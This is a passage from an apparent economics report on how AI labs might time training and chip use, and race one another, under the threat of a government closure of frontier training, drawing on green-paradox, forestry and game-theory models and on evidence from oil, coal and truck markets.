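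Sarkis (2026), in *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition*, finds a much smaller effect. In this model a carbon price rises gradually until emissions are about 52 percent lower, and most of the reduction takes 35 to 40 years. Resource owners know the whole path in advance, which gives them a reason to extract early, but Sarkis describes the result as "at most, a quantitatively small Green Paradox response". The long decline in extraction that follows is far larger than any early increase.

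The two results can be reconciled because they rest on different assumptions about policy. Sarkis assumes that owners know future policy with certainty and that it tightens over decades, so they have no sudden loss to avoid. Barnett's shock arrives without warning and ends fossil fuel use at once. A sudden ban on frontier training would be closer to Barnett's case, and a cap that tightened slightly each year would be closer to Sarkis's.

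### Why chips are different

Idle chip time can't be recovered, so a lab has reason to keep its chips busy whether or not it expects closure. If its chips already run at full capacity, it can't respond to the threat by using them more, as an oil owner could by pumping faster.

A lab that expects a restriction can change how it uses the chips it has already installed. If the restriction would ban training but allow inference, the lab has to train before it takes effect but can still run inference afterwards. The lab can therefore bring training forward and serve fewer customers in the meantime. This is a form of front-loading, which means moving purchases or training forward because of an expected restriction.

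The finished model's weights may keep their value after closure, because the lab can still sell access to the model. Sinn points out that oil owners who fear expropriation can extract quickly and keep the money in Swiss bank accounts. Weights are the lab's equivalent of those accounts, since they store the value of past chip time in a form that a ban on training doesn't affect.

Closure might even make the last models more valuable, because no better ones would replace them. Suppose an hour of chip time earns $2 if the lab uses it to serve customers. The same hour spent on training adds $1.20 a year to what a model earns, and a better model normally replaces it after 18 months. The hour of training is then worth $1.80, so the lab serves customers. Now suppose there is a one-in-four chance that closure will keep the model in use for three years instead. The training hour is worth $2.25 on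 average, and the lab trains. (These numbers are invented, and they ignore interest and any fall in prices after closure.)

This argument assumes that the rule does not restrict finished models. If a government also restricts the use of powerful models, the weights lose value along with the chips, as happened for several weeks when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A lab that expected such restrictions would do better to keep serving customers while it could. A requirement to use a minimum share of compute for inference would also limit how far a lab could shift chips to training.

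### When to start a training run

A forest is in some ways a better comparison than an oil well. Trees grow if left standing, just as a training run improves if the lab waits for better algorithms. But a fire may destroy the trees before the owner cuts them. *The effects of the risk of fire on the optimal rotation* (Reed, 1984) showed that the risk of fire has the same effect as a higher discount rate, so the owner should usually cut sooner.

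Suppose a lab has one large training run to do on chips it already owns. The run is worth W if it starts today, after subtracting the inference revenue the lab gives up. Waiting raises this value at rate a, because algorithms improve. The lab discounts future earnings at rate r, and closure would end its chance to train. A plan to start in t years is therefore worth

W × e^((a − r − h)t)

today. This increases with t only if a is greater than r + h. With a = 35 percent and r = 10 percent, the lab should wait if the closure rate is below 25 percent a year and start at once if it is higher. At a closure rate of 10 percent, waiting six months makes the run worth about 8 percent more in expectation. At 40 percent, the same wait makes it worth about 7 percent less.

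If *a* never changed, a lab facing a low closure rate would wait forever. In reality, the gains from waiting should eventually shrink, for instance when the lab has used up its best new ideas. Suppose *a* begins at 60 percent and falls by 20 percentage points a year. With no closure risk, the lab starts after two and a half years, when *a* has fallen to 10 percent. With a closure rate of 20 percent, it starts a year earlier.

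The rule above treats the run as a total loss if closure comes first, but if closure is only a pause, the lab can train when it ends. If the chance to train later is worth half as much as the chance to train now, closure destroys only half the value, and the lab should wait unless the closure rate is above 50 percent. *When and to what extent do risk premia work?* (Price, 2011) examines a similar complication in forestry, where some timber may be worth salvaging.

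In a 2025 update, Epoch AI estimated that each year algorithmic progress triples what a lab can do with a given amount of compute, with a range from two to six times. The value of a training run need not triple too. If every tenfold increase in effective compute doubled a run's value, a would be about 33 percent, and the lab should start at once if the closure rate exceeded 23 percent. Across Epoch AI's range, that cutoff would run from about 11 to 44 percent.

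The doubling is an assumption, and a lab's own estimate could be very different. The estimate of algorithmic progress may also be too low by now if AI systems have sped up algorithms research. Faster progress would give labs more reason to wait, unless it also made governments more likely to intervene.

### An uncertain date and an announced date

If the government announces when training must stop, and labs believe it, they have less reason to start immediately because they know they can train until then. But the run has to finish before the deadline, so each month of waiting leaves one less month to train.

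Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, studied a very similar problem. Their deadline was not a legal one. They used it to work out which lab would have trained the largest model by a given date. In the simplest version, a lab spends a fixed budget on hardware when it starts, and new hardware improves at rate g. If the run starts at time S and must end at time T, the total compute is proportional to

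e^(gS) × (T − S).

This is largest when the run lasts 1/g years. A shorter run would give up too much training time, and a longer one would start with hardware that was too old.

With hardware improving at about 28 percent a year, the best length for a training run was 3.6 years. It fell to 1.2 years when Sevilla and colleagues included better algorithms, and to 6.5 months when they also included growing budgets. In an addition from May 2026, the best length is 10.2 months for labs that keep adding new chips during the run.

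These figures use estimates of progress from 2022 or earlier. Epoch AI's 2025 update combined threefold yearly algorithmic progress with hardware that gets 1.35 times better per dollar each year, and put the longest sensible run at 8.6 months. A lab that trains only on installed chips gains nothing from newer hardware, so g should include only algorithmic progress. The same formula then gives about 11 months, or 7 to 17 months across Epoch AI's range for algorithmic progress.

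An announced ban can therefore delay a run that an uncertain threat would have brought forward. If a is 33 percent, r is 10 percent and the closure rate is 30 percent, the lab should start now. If the government replaced this threat with a ban certain to take effect in two years, the lab should wait about 13 months and then train until the deadline. Other labs doing the same calculation would do their largest training runs in the same final months. But if they suspected the government might act before the announced date, they would again have a reason to start early.

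Uncertainty also makes long runs riskier. At a closure rate of 25 percent, an 11-month run has about a 20 percent chance of not finishing in time, compared with 6 percent for a three-month run. Labs could reduce this risk by saving usable versions of the model along the way, or by training for less time on more chips. Epoch AI found that training times for frontier language models have instead grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020.

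Labs that rent their chips can wait longer before training. Sevilla and colleagues expect them to train briefly on many chips close to a deadline, because rental prices fall over time. A lab can do this if it needs only a small fraction of the available chips, but probably not if every lab tries to rent before the same ban.

Resource economics also suggests that uncertainty does not always lead to a rush. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1981), in *Resource Depletion Under Technological Uncertainty*, studied how owners use a natural resource when nobody knows when a new technology will arrive. In many cases, this uncertainty makes owners use a small stock faster at first but conserve more of a large one.

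### Paying for training and attracting attention

A lab can't move all its chips from inference to training, because inference revenue helps pay for training. Customers who can't get enough capacity may also switch to a competitor and stay there. The lab would probably begin by turning away its least profitable work, so each chip it moved would cost more than the last. A lab with plenty of money from investors could move more chips than one that relies on its customers to cover its costs.

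The timing rule also assumes that starting a run doesn't change the closure rate. Reed and Apaloo's *Evaluating the effects of risk on the economics of juvenile spacing* deals with a similar problem in forestry, where thinning may temporarily increase the risk of fire. If thinning doesn't affect the risk, the owner can add the chance of fire to the discount rate. Otherwise, the owner also has to weigh the extra risk against the benefits of thinning.

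A very large or alarming training run could likewise lead a government to act sooner. Before starting one, a lab should weigh what it would gain against the added chance of closure multiplied by the losses closure would cause. But the lab has little reason to count other companies' losses.

Suppose an early start would earn a lab $1 billion and add two percentage points to the chance of closure. Closure would cost all labs together $100 billion, of which this lab would bear $20 billion. The added risk costs the lab $400 million on average, so it goes ahead. The average cost to all the labs is $2 billion, twice what the early start is worth. If every lab reasons this way, they may together bring about a closure that none of them wanted. (The example leaves out what the run and the closure would mean for the public.)

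Barnett finds a similar effect in his model. If the planner counts only part of the climate damage from extraction, fossil fuel production increases whichever shock the planner expects, so a run gets larger and a reverse run can disappear. In a version with only a few oil companies, the run still happens but is smaller, because the companies can better keep production low.

Frontier AI also has only a few leading companies, so each would bear a substantial part of the loss from closure, which gives them more reason for restraint than many small labs would have. But a lab that expected to be ahead when training stopped might not see closure as a loss.

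## Theory: how rivals turn the risk into a race

A lab with no rivals can wait for better algorithms or cheaper chips, and its main risk is closure. If it has rivals, it also risks losing its place to one of them. It may then act earlier than it would alone in order to act before they do, which economists call preemption. Preemption can eliminate the value of waiting, even without a threat of regulation.

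### Moving first or waiting together

Imagine two companies that could each launch a new product. Launching first in year 5 would be worth $100 million. An earlier launch costs more, so it would be worth only $90 million in year 4, $75 million in year 3, $55 million in year 2 and $30 million in year 1. Whoever comes second gets $55 million. (The numbers are invented.)

A company with no rival would wait until year 5. If it had a rival, it couldn't wait that long, because the rival would launch in year 4 and earn $90 million instead of $55 million. The same reasoning rules out years 4 and 3, but not year 2, when launching first is worth no more than launching second. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) showed that the threat of preemption equalizes two firms' profits in this way, though the result doesn't carry over to markets with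 more firms.

They also found that two firms can avoid the rush if jumping ahead gains them little. If both firms could launch together in year 5 and earn $95 million each, neither would jump to year 4 for $90 million. Launching late together is then an equilibrium, meaning neither firm gains by changing its own plan alone.

Uncertainty about the project's value gives each firm a reason to wait, as it does for a single lab. Mason and Weeds (2003) found that preemption reduces, and may eliminate, the value of the option to wait. But rivalry can also lengthen the wait. *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition* (Weeds, 1999) models two firms that may invest in competing research projects with uncertain returns. In one kind of equilibrium, one firm invests before the other. In another, both wait longer than a firm with no rival would, because each fears that starting would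 set off a patent race.

A threat of closure would make this shared patience harder to keep up, because the chance to invest later might disappear.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of the AI race. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI, and each can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. Having more teams, or more enmity between them, can raise the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Knowing more about the other teams also raises it, a result the paper describes as surprising. But each team chooses its level of safety only once, so it cannot respond if a rival slows down.

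### Tan's option game

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, applies preemption to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people do. Two players, which could be companies or countries, compete to deploy it. The first to deploy is the leader and pays a cost I. With probability q the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. Otherwise the system causes a catastrophe that costs each player D. The leader's expected payoff is

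L = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

and the follower's is

F = SqV − (1 − q)D.

A player would rather lead than follow when L is greater than F. Both formulas contain the same expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, so it cancels, and the player prefers to lead once the prize exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)q).

This is the preemption threshold. Whether deployment is worth its cost is a separate matter. The leader breaks even only when L reaches zero, which requires a prize of

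(I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q).

In a race where the winner gets everything (S = 0), with q = 0.8, I = 1 and D = 10, the preemption threshold is 1.25 and the break-even threshold is 3.75. If the prize is worth 2, the leader expects to lose 1.4 and the follower expects to lose 2, so each player still wants to go first. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region".

Doubling D to 20 leaves the preemption threshold at 1.25 but raises the break-even threshold to 6.25. Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe does not deter the race and only widens the range in which players race at an expected loss. A planner who cared about both players would count D twice, so with D at its original value of 10, the planner would wait for a prize of 6.25.

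Tan also considers players who think they are safer than their rivals. A player that puts its own chance of success at 80 percent and its rival's at 70 percent gains an extra 1 from going first, because it believes this makes a catastrophe less likely. In the example, that lowers its preemption threshold from 1.25 to zero. Both players can believe they are the safer one, although they can't both be right. In this version, a larger D speeds up the race.

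Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. If the follower received 40 percent, the preemption and break-even thresholds would both be 6.25, and nobody would deploy at an expected loss.

### Does the catastrophe really cancel?

The cancellation depends on the assumption that if a player holds back, its rival will deploy. Tan makes this assumption by comparing L with F, because F is the follower's payoff after its rival has deployed. If the rival would also hold back, there would be no catastrophe, and waiting would be worth zero instead of −2. A player facing a prize of 2 would then be right to wait.

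Let k be the chance that the rival deploys if the player waits. With S at zero, the player should deploy only if the prize exceeds

(I + (1 − k)(1 − q)D) / q.

In the example, this is 1.25 if the rival is certain to deploy, 2.5 if the odds are even, and 3.75 if the rival is certain to wait. So D cancels completely only when k is exactly 1. At even odds, doubling D raises the threshold from 2.5 to 3.75. (This extension of Tan's model ignores the chance to deploy later, which would make waiting still more attractive.)

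Tan recognizes that D can matter in other settings. In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike can expect peace, so a more destructive war raises the threshold for striking first. When S is zero, Tan's formula for that threshold is the same as the break-even formula for AGI. Tan also discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who found that cooperation can be stable if the cost of misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their players choose before the race begins, whereas in an ongoing race the rival's acceleration is the default.

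That may describe some rivals, but the algebra can't establish how rivals behave. At a prize of 2, a player should deploy if it expects its rival to deploy and wait if it expects restraint. The model is therefore better evidence that fear of a rival can sustain a race than that a race is inevitable.

Tan's thresholds also don't account for the option to wait. The prize's value fluctuates randomly in the model, but Tan compares payoffs at a single moment, so the fluctuations don't affect the result. Tan leaves pricing that option to future work.

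### How much liability would stop the race

One of Tan's remedies is to make the leader privately liable for deploying an unsafe system. The follower would not share this cost, so it would not cancel. If the leader must pay an extra amount P when its system fails, the preemption threshold rises to

(I + (1 − q)P) / ((1 − 2S)q).

The December 2025 draft of *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) gives a formula for the liability needed to stop players from racing at a loss, S(I + (1 − q)D)/(1 − S), that doesn't follow from the draft's own equations. When the winner takes everything, S is zero and the formula gives zero, so the most intense race would need no liability. But under the draft's equations, when S is zero, the preemption threshold reaches the break-even threshold only if the liability P is at least D, which is 10 in the example.

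The May 2026 version drops that condition and sets P at 2D, or 20. This does follow from the equations. It raises the preemption threshold to 6.25, the planner's threshold, so the players wait until deployment is worthwhile for the two of them together. However, the liability also adds to the leader's expected costs, so a leader that deployed at 6.25 would still expect to lose 2, the same as the follower.

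The equation also differs from the text in that the leader pays only if its system fails, whereas Tan writes that a leader that deploys without a safety certificate would lose its deposit whether or not a failure follows. If it always lost the deposit, a deposit of 4 would have the same effect on the threshold as a liability of 20. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and presents the rule as a guide to direction.

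### Racing when each firm can see the other stop

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said. Amodei agreed but thought such a pause would be very hard to enforce. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* (2026) with this exchange and ask why coordination is so hard.

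In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same constant speed until they stop, and stopping is permanent. A firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. Pushing the most advanced technology further risks a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever. Once both firms have stopped, the risk ends.

If a firm is level with its rival and expects the rival to stand still, continuing for a moment raises its profits by some percentage but risks losing everything. The firm should continue while the growth rate of its profits exceeds the disaster rate. Fudenberg and Koh's stopping threshold is the first point at which it no longer does.

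In one of their examples, two firms compete for shares of a prize that grows as their technology improves. With the parameter values from their charts, progress raises the prize at a rate of 0.3. When the firms are level, winning share from the rival adds another 0.5 to the growth of a firm's profits. The disaster rate starts at 0.2 and rises as technology advances, reaching the threshold of 0.8 at a technology level of about 3.5. If progress did not affect the firms' shares, they would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.3, at a level of about 1.0.

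If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the threshold. A firm can stop there knowing that its rival will see this and have no reason to continue either. The firms may also stop earlier, but in this example no equilibrium ends below a level of about 1.9.

In *Racing to Ruin*, a higher disaster rate makes the firms stop sooner, whereas a worse catastrophe in Tan's basic model doesn't change when players deploy. The results differ because each firm in *Racing to Ruin* can change what its rival does by holding back. This supports the view that Tan's cancellation depends on k being 1.

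### Delay and distrust

Suppose instead that a firm learns only after some delay that its rival has stopped. In the meantime, the firm that stopped first keeps losing ground and the risk of disaster continues. If the average delay exceeds a critical length, there is an equilibrium in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain, although there may be others in which they do stop. With a constant disaster rate of 1, the critical length is 15 units of time. With a rate of 0.6, the same formula gives 7.

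When each firm learns quickly enough what the other is doing, both always stop eventually. Each would rather stop second, so they may pass the threshold while waiting for the other to stop. But holding out gains a firm only a small lead if its rival soon finds out, and both are worse off if neither stops. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, under some further conditions, the expected overshoot shrinks to zero roughly in proportion to the delay in finding out.

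Distrust can do more damage, because each firm may suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop, whatever it learns. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster in every equilibrium. With somewhat more trust, they may either stop at once or race forever. With high trust, two rational firms could still race forever, but the chance of this falls with the square of the odds each firm gives that the other is rational.

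In the numerical example, with an average delay of 2 units, the firms can agree to stop once each sees at least a 9 percent chance that the other is rational. Trust counts as high when that chance is above about 17 percent. If it is 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms race forever is at most about 4 percent. These thresholds are low partly because racing is dangerous. The disaster rate is ten times the rate at which the firms discount future profits, so even a small chance that the rival will stop is worth taking.

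Faster news about whether a rival has stopped can make it harder for firms to stop racing. If each firm thinks its rival has about an 8 percent chance of being rational, they can stop together when the average delay in this news is 3 units. If the delay falls below about 2.3, they no longer can, because each would rather keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Stopping becomes possible again only when the delay falls below about 0.6, because stopping first is then worthwhile.

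All of this assumes that stopping is permanent, but a lab that pauses training can normally start again. Fudenberg and Koh note that their threshold no longer limits the race if firms can resume. Threats to resume could prolong racing, but they could also persuade both firms to stop earlier.

### Slowing down to let safety catch up

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can change speed whenever they like. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety. The firms can race, or they can pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety does.

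Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms pace instead of racing, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that paces alone gives up (1 − g)α, because its rival's progress still lowers its profits at the full rate. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two losses with the "effective hazard", the constant disaster rate at which racing would be worth as much as it is under the actual, changing risk.

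When α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the possible equilibria depend on the effective hazard. If it is below 0.5, permanent pacing cannot be an equilibrium when each firm's strategy depends only on the current state of the race, because either firm would do better to race. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Above 1, pacing is still an equilibrium but universal racing isn't, because a firm would gain by slowing down even while its rival raced.

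In the middle range, the two firms can sustain pacing by threatening that if either breaks away, both will race from then on. The threat is weaker if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider the case where a lab develops AI models internally and reveals them only when it deploys them. The longer the lag before deployment, the bigger the lead a lab can build before its rival responds.

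Under the formula, pacing can work with a lag of up to about 0.61 units of time, given the same α, β and g, a discount rate of 3 and a constant disaster rate of 0.9 whenever technology is ahead of safety. If the disaster rate is 0.6, the longest workable lag is about 0.09. A modest fall in the danger can therefore mean that labs need to know about each other's internal models much sooner for pacing to work. If the effective hazard is 1 or more, pacing can work with any lag.

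### Adding a policy closure

In the models of Tan and of Fudenberg and Koh, the race ends in a disaster, which is bad for everyone. The models don't include a policy closure, which could leave labs with valuable businesses and could leave one of them permanently ahead.

A small change to the model in *Racing to Ruin* shows the effect of the first difference. Suppose the event that ends the race leaves each firm with 70 percent of its profits instead of none. A firm deciding whether to continue should then count only 30 percent of the event's rate, because it would lose only 30 percent of its profits. In the example with the growing prize, firms would stop at a technology level of about 6.5 instead of about 3.5. If the event took none of their profits, it would give them no reason to stop.

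An example with two labs shows the second difference. They start with equal shares of a market worth $100 billion. Each can rush out a better model this year at a cost of c billion, perhaps by paying more for chips or cutting back on tests. With probability p, the government closes frontier training at the end of the year, which freezes the labs' market shares. If that happens and only one lab has rushed, it gets $60 billion and its rival gets $40 billion. If both have rushed, or neither has, they get $50 billion each. Without closure, the slower lab catches up and they also get $50 billion each.

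If its rival waits, a lab that rushes expects

60p + 50(1 − p) − c = 50 + 10p − c,

compared with 50 if it waits. If its rival rushes, the lab expects 50 − c from rushing and 50 − 10p from waiting. Rushing is therefore better by 10p − c whatever the rival does. When 10p is greater than c, rushing is what game theorists call a dominant choice. Both labs rush, neither gets ahead, and each ends up c worse off than if both had waited.

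With a 30 percent chance of closure and a cost of $2 billion, the expected payoffs in billions of dollars are:

| | Rival waits | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab waits | 50 for each | 47 for the lab, 51 for the rival |
| Lab rushes | 51 for the lab, 47 for the rival | 48 for each |

Without a threat of closure, neither lab would pay to rush, because its lead would not last. At this cost, a race starts once the chance of closure exceeds 20 percent. The race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab's best choice leaves both worse off.

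### What the example depends on

The most important assumption is that closure freezes a lead that would otherwise disappear. Suppose that a fraction n of the $10 billion advantage lasts if there is a closure, and a fraction m lasts if there isn't. Rushing then gains a lab

10(pn + (1 − p)m) − c.

A higher chance of closure raises this only if n is greater than m. In the original example, n is 1 and m is 0, which is the case most favorable to a race.

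Some rules would preserve much less of a lead. If a cap allowed every lab to train up to the leader's current level, the slower lab could still catch up, and n would be close to zero. The slower lab might also improve its products without new training or win customers with lower prices. A ban on all new frontier models would probably preserve more of the lead.

Leads might also last longer without closure than the example assumes. If a better model helps a lab build the next one faster, the lab's advantage could grow. Suppose the $10 billion advantage would grow to $15 billion without closure but stay at $10 billion with it. The expected gain from rushing, before its cost, is then $15 billion with no threat of closure and $13.5 billion with a 30 percent chance of it. The labs would race hard either way, but the threat would slightly weaken the race. People who expect AI to speed up its own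 development therefore have more reason to expect racing in general, but less reason to think that the threat of a freeze causes it.

The example also assumes that closure doesn't shrink the market and that rushing doesn't make closure more likely. If closure cut the market to $70 billion, a lab would gain 7p from being ahead instead of 10p. At a 30 percent chance and a cost of $2 billion, it would still rush, but only just. If each lab that rushed also added five percentage points to the chance of closure, waiting would be the better choice whatever the rival did, because rushing would increase the risk to the lab's own business.

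Closure also affects labs differently once one of them is ahead. In the original example, a lab that has rushed alone gains $10 billion if closure follows, so it has a reason to ask the government for closure. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that government intervention to slow AI could mainly protect the leading firms' profits.

Finally, the labs choose only once. If they face the same choice every year until closure, each can promise to wait as long as the other does, and to rush every year if the other breaks the agreement. A lab that breaks it gains 10p − c in the first year and then pays c each year until closure. With a yearly discount factor of δ, the agreement holds if

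10p(1 − δ(1 − p)) ≤ c.

With a cost of $2 billion and a discount factor of 0.9, the agreement can hold as long as the chance of closure is no more than about 42 percent a year. Above that, closure is too likely to come before the other lab can retaliate. This result also depends on each lab finding out within a year whether the other has rushed. If a lab could hide a training run for longer, the agreement would break down at a lower chance of closure.

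## Evidence from other industries facing an expected restriction

Economists have studied owners of oil, forests, coal plants and trucks who expected a government to restrict or seize what they owned. These cases can be used to test two of the theory's predictions: that owners will buy earlier if a rule will exempt what they already own, and that they will invest less if it could apply to existing assets.

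### Oil and forests in insecure countries

In *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, Bohn and Deacon (1997) tested whether the fear of losing a resource mainly speeds up its use or holds back investment in the equipment to extract it. This working paper was the basis for the 2000 study that Sinn discusses.

The study first built an index of how secure ownership is in each country. Using 3,225 country-year observations, it estimated how investment varied with the form of government and with events such as revolutions and constitutional changes, after controlling for income, schooling and trade. The index is the part of that estimate that comes from the political variables.

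Companies drilled more oil wells in safer countries. A difference of one standard deviation in the security index was associated with a 46 percent difference in drilling and a 25 percent difference in the share of known reserves pumped each year. Forests showed the opposite pattern. Across 71 countries between 1980 and 1985, the riskier ones lost more forest. The same difference in the index was associated with a difference of 2.3 percentage points in the five-year change in forest, about half the average change.

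Bohn and Deacon argue that the risk of losing a resource affects forests and oil differently because oil extraction needs more equipment. Cutting down trees takes mostly labor, so an owner who fears losing a forest can clear it quickly. Oil needs wells and pumps, which a government could seize before they have paid for themselves, so the same fear can discourage drilling.

The weakest point is that the oil results come from comparing countries. When Bohn and Deacon controlled for fixed differences between countries, the index no longer had a statistically significant effect on drilling or production, because it changes little within a country over time. Something else about safe countries, such as better access to engineers, could therefore explain why companies drill more there. Political purges, one component of the index, are also oddly associated with higher investment, which Bohn and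 Deacon suspect reflects a difference between Latin American and African countries.

In separate analyses of oil production in 25 countries, ownership security had a significant effect in seven. In four of these, owners pumped faster when ownership was more secure, but in Iran, Iraq and Oman they pumped faster when it was less secure.

A further test separated the type of government from political upheaval. Owners pumped faster in democracies, but also in countries with frequent assassinations, guerrilla warfare or constitutional changes away from democracy. Bohn and Deacon tentatively suggest that the type of government indicates how safe the equipment is, while upheavals indicate how safe the oil in the ground is. For a lab, the equivalent threats would be to the cluster it has yet to build and to its right to train on the one it has.

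*Ownership Risk and the Use of Common-Pool Natural Resources* offers another explanation for the mixed results. In its model, several firms share one resource and know that the government may expel some of them, but not which ones. A firm that survives would have fewer competitors for what is left, so each firm has a reason not to use everything now. A lab would also have a reason to wait if it thought its rivals might be shut down while it was spared.

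### A climate bill that never became law

In June 2009 the US House of Representatives passed the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped greenhouse gas emissions and cut them by 83 percent by 2050. The Senate worked on a similar bill for the next year and then gave up. On the website Intrade, people could bet on whether the country would have a cap-and-trade system by the end of 2010. The price of the bet gave a rough daily estimate of the chance that a law would pass. That estimate peaked at 57 percent when the House voted for the bill.

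*Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation* (Norman and Schlenker, 2024) compares daily changes in this probability with daily changes in the price of oil for delivery 1 to 24 months later. As the green paradox predicts, oil became cheaper when a cap looked more likely. The paper estimates that going from no chance of a law to certainty would lower oil prices by 3.4 percent. On the 26 days when the probability moved by at least five percentage points, the estimated effect was 7.1 percent. The direction of the effect matches Barnett's estimates for the oil market.

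Oil might also have become cheaper because traders thought the bill would hurt the economy. But copper and aluminum prices, which also depend on growth, did not respond significantly. The amount of oil in storage fell along with the price, whereas weak demand would normally have increased it. And oil prices did not move the day before the probability did, as they might have if the oil market were influencing the bets.

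Norman and Schlenker calculated the extra oil consumption from the price change rather than measuring it, using an outside estimate of how much more oil people buy when it gets cheaper. They estimate that passing the bill would have raised global oil use by 2 percent before the cap took hold, and that the debate alone added about one day's worth of global oil use over 20 months, or less than 0.2 percent. The probabilities are also rough, because few people traded the bets. On days with any trading, the median volume was 12.

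Lemoine (2017), in *Green Expectations*, studied one weekend in the same episode. On Saturday, April 24, 2010, Senator Lindsey Graham, the only Republican sponsor of the Senate's carbon-pricing bill, withdrew his support two days before its planned unveiling. If the threat of a carbon price had been holding down the price of coal, that price should have risen once the threat receded.

Coal futures rose that Monday. Lemoine (2013), an early draft, estimated the increase at $1.30 per short ton, and Lemoine's June 2013 draft estimated it at around 2 percent. The method compared that Monday's price change with those on the 60 or 200 trading days around it.

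In the published paper, Lemoine attributes the rise to an increase in coal storage. Coal is worth storing only if someone can burn it profitably later, so owners had more reason to use up their coal while the bill looked likely to pass, and more reason to keep it once the bill collapsed. Lemoine estimates that the legislative process may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions by April 2010. The United States emitted more than 5 billion tons a year at the time, so this effect is also small.

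Other news can easily distort a study of one weekend, and Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill was unfolding in the same week. The size of the effect is also hard to reconcile with Norman and Schlenker's results. In Lemoine's data, the chance of a law by the end of 2010 fell from about 30 percent in the days before the walkout to 22 percent that Monday. If this 8-point fall raised the price of coal by 2 percent, certain passage would have lowered it by about 25 percent. Norman and Schlenker's estimate for coal is 1 percent and not statistically significant.

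Lemoine warns against relying on the exact prices of bets that few people traded, so expectations may have shifted by more than 8 points. Norman and Schlenker suggest that air quality rules already limited American coal so tightly that a climate bill would have made little difference. Either way, the evidence is much weaker for coal than for oil.

Selling more oil eventually requires more wells, so the threat of a cap can bring forward investment as well as sales. Norman and Schlenker cite a 2018 study by Merrill, which found that oil and gas companies sped up investment in wells when climate bills came out of committee in Congress. This seems to contradict Bohn and Deacon's result, but the threats were different. A government could seize wells at any time, whereas the climate bills left several years for a new well to pay for itself. A well's output also declines steadily after drilling,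 so a well, like a chip, earns much of its value early.

A similar study of AI could look at the rental price of chips on days when the chance of a training restriction changes. The price should rise when a restriction becomes more likely, because labs that fear a ban want more chip time before it starts. The price of oil moves the other way, because owners who fear a cap sell more.

### Coal plants before the Acid Rain Program

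The US Acid Rain Program, which limited sulfur dioxide from power plants, became law in November 1990. The limits took effect at the start of 1995 for 263 generating units with high emissions. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) used the four years in between to test three predictions: that coal would become cheaper, that the plants would burn more of it, and that they would burn coal with more sulfur.

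The researchers studied monthly coal deliveries from 1986 to 1994. For the amount and type of coal, they preferred to compare plants that would face the limits in 1995 with other plants in the same states.

Coal bought on the spot market, without a long contract, was 9 percent cheaper in 1990–1992 than in the previous three years, and the discount for high-sulfur coal grew by about 40 percent. Yet the plants facing the 1995 limits did not buy significantly more coal than other plants, and they did not switch to dirtier coal. Their spot purchases became cleaner from 1991, probably because the plants were already preparing to comply.

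Even the fall in price is less certain than it looks. Coal was unusually expensive in 1988, which raises the average for the earlier period. Measured against 1989 alone, the fall is about half as large, but the government had announced its plan by then, so prices may already have reflected it. By 1994, the last year before the limits, coal cost more than in 1989. Di Maria and colleagues suggest that a seven-month miners' strike in 1993 may explain the recovery. Since the price fell for all plants at once, the study also can't rule out other causes that affected the whole market.

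Plants that got over 40 percent of their coal on the spot market did increase their purchases, by about 14 to 17 percent relative to other plants facing the 1995 limits. Most coal was sold under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, and plants tied to these contracts could not take much advantage of cheap spot coal.

This result calls for some caution because high demand might have caused the high spot share. A plant that needs more coal than its contracts provide has to buy the rest on the spot market. The result still held when Di Maria and colleagues changed the cutoff and when they used each plant's average spot share over the whole period.

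Besides contracts, another obstacle was that most of the plants already ran close to full capacity, and it made little sense to expand an old plant for a gain that would last four years. Some states also required plants to submit compliance plans in advance, and plants in those states moved to cleaner coal sooner.

A lab could face similar limits. If it has promised chip time to customers for several years, it can't easily move those chips to training when a restriction looks likely. If it has committed to buying chips for several years, it can't easily cut its orders either. Long contracts should therefore weaken both responses to a threat, unless they allow renegotiation. Several coal plants did renegotiate their contracts before 1995 to get cleaner coal.

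### Trucks, wind farms and timber

American emission standards for heavy trucks apply to new vehicles, so fleets can keep using the trucks they already have. If engines that meet a new standard cost more, fleets have a reason to buy just before it takes effect. This makes trucks one of the closest matches to a ban on chip purchases that exempts installed hardware.

Rittenhouse and Zaragoza-Watkins (2017), in *Anticipation and Environmental Regulation*, modeled sales and retirements of Class 8 trucks, the heaviest kind. They found that sales spiked just before new standards took effect and slumped afterwards. The slump suggests that many buyers had moved purchases forward rather than bought extra trucks.

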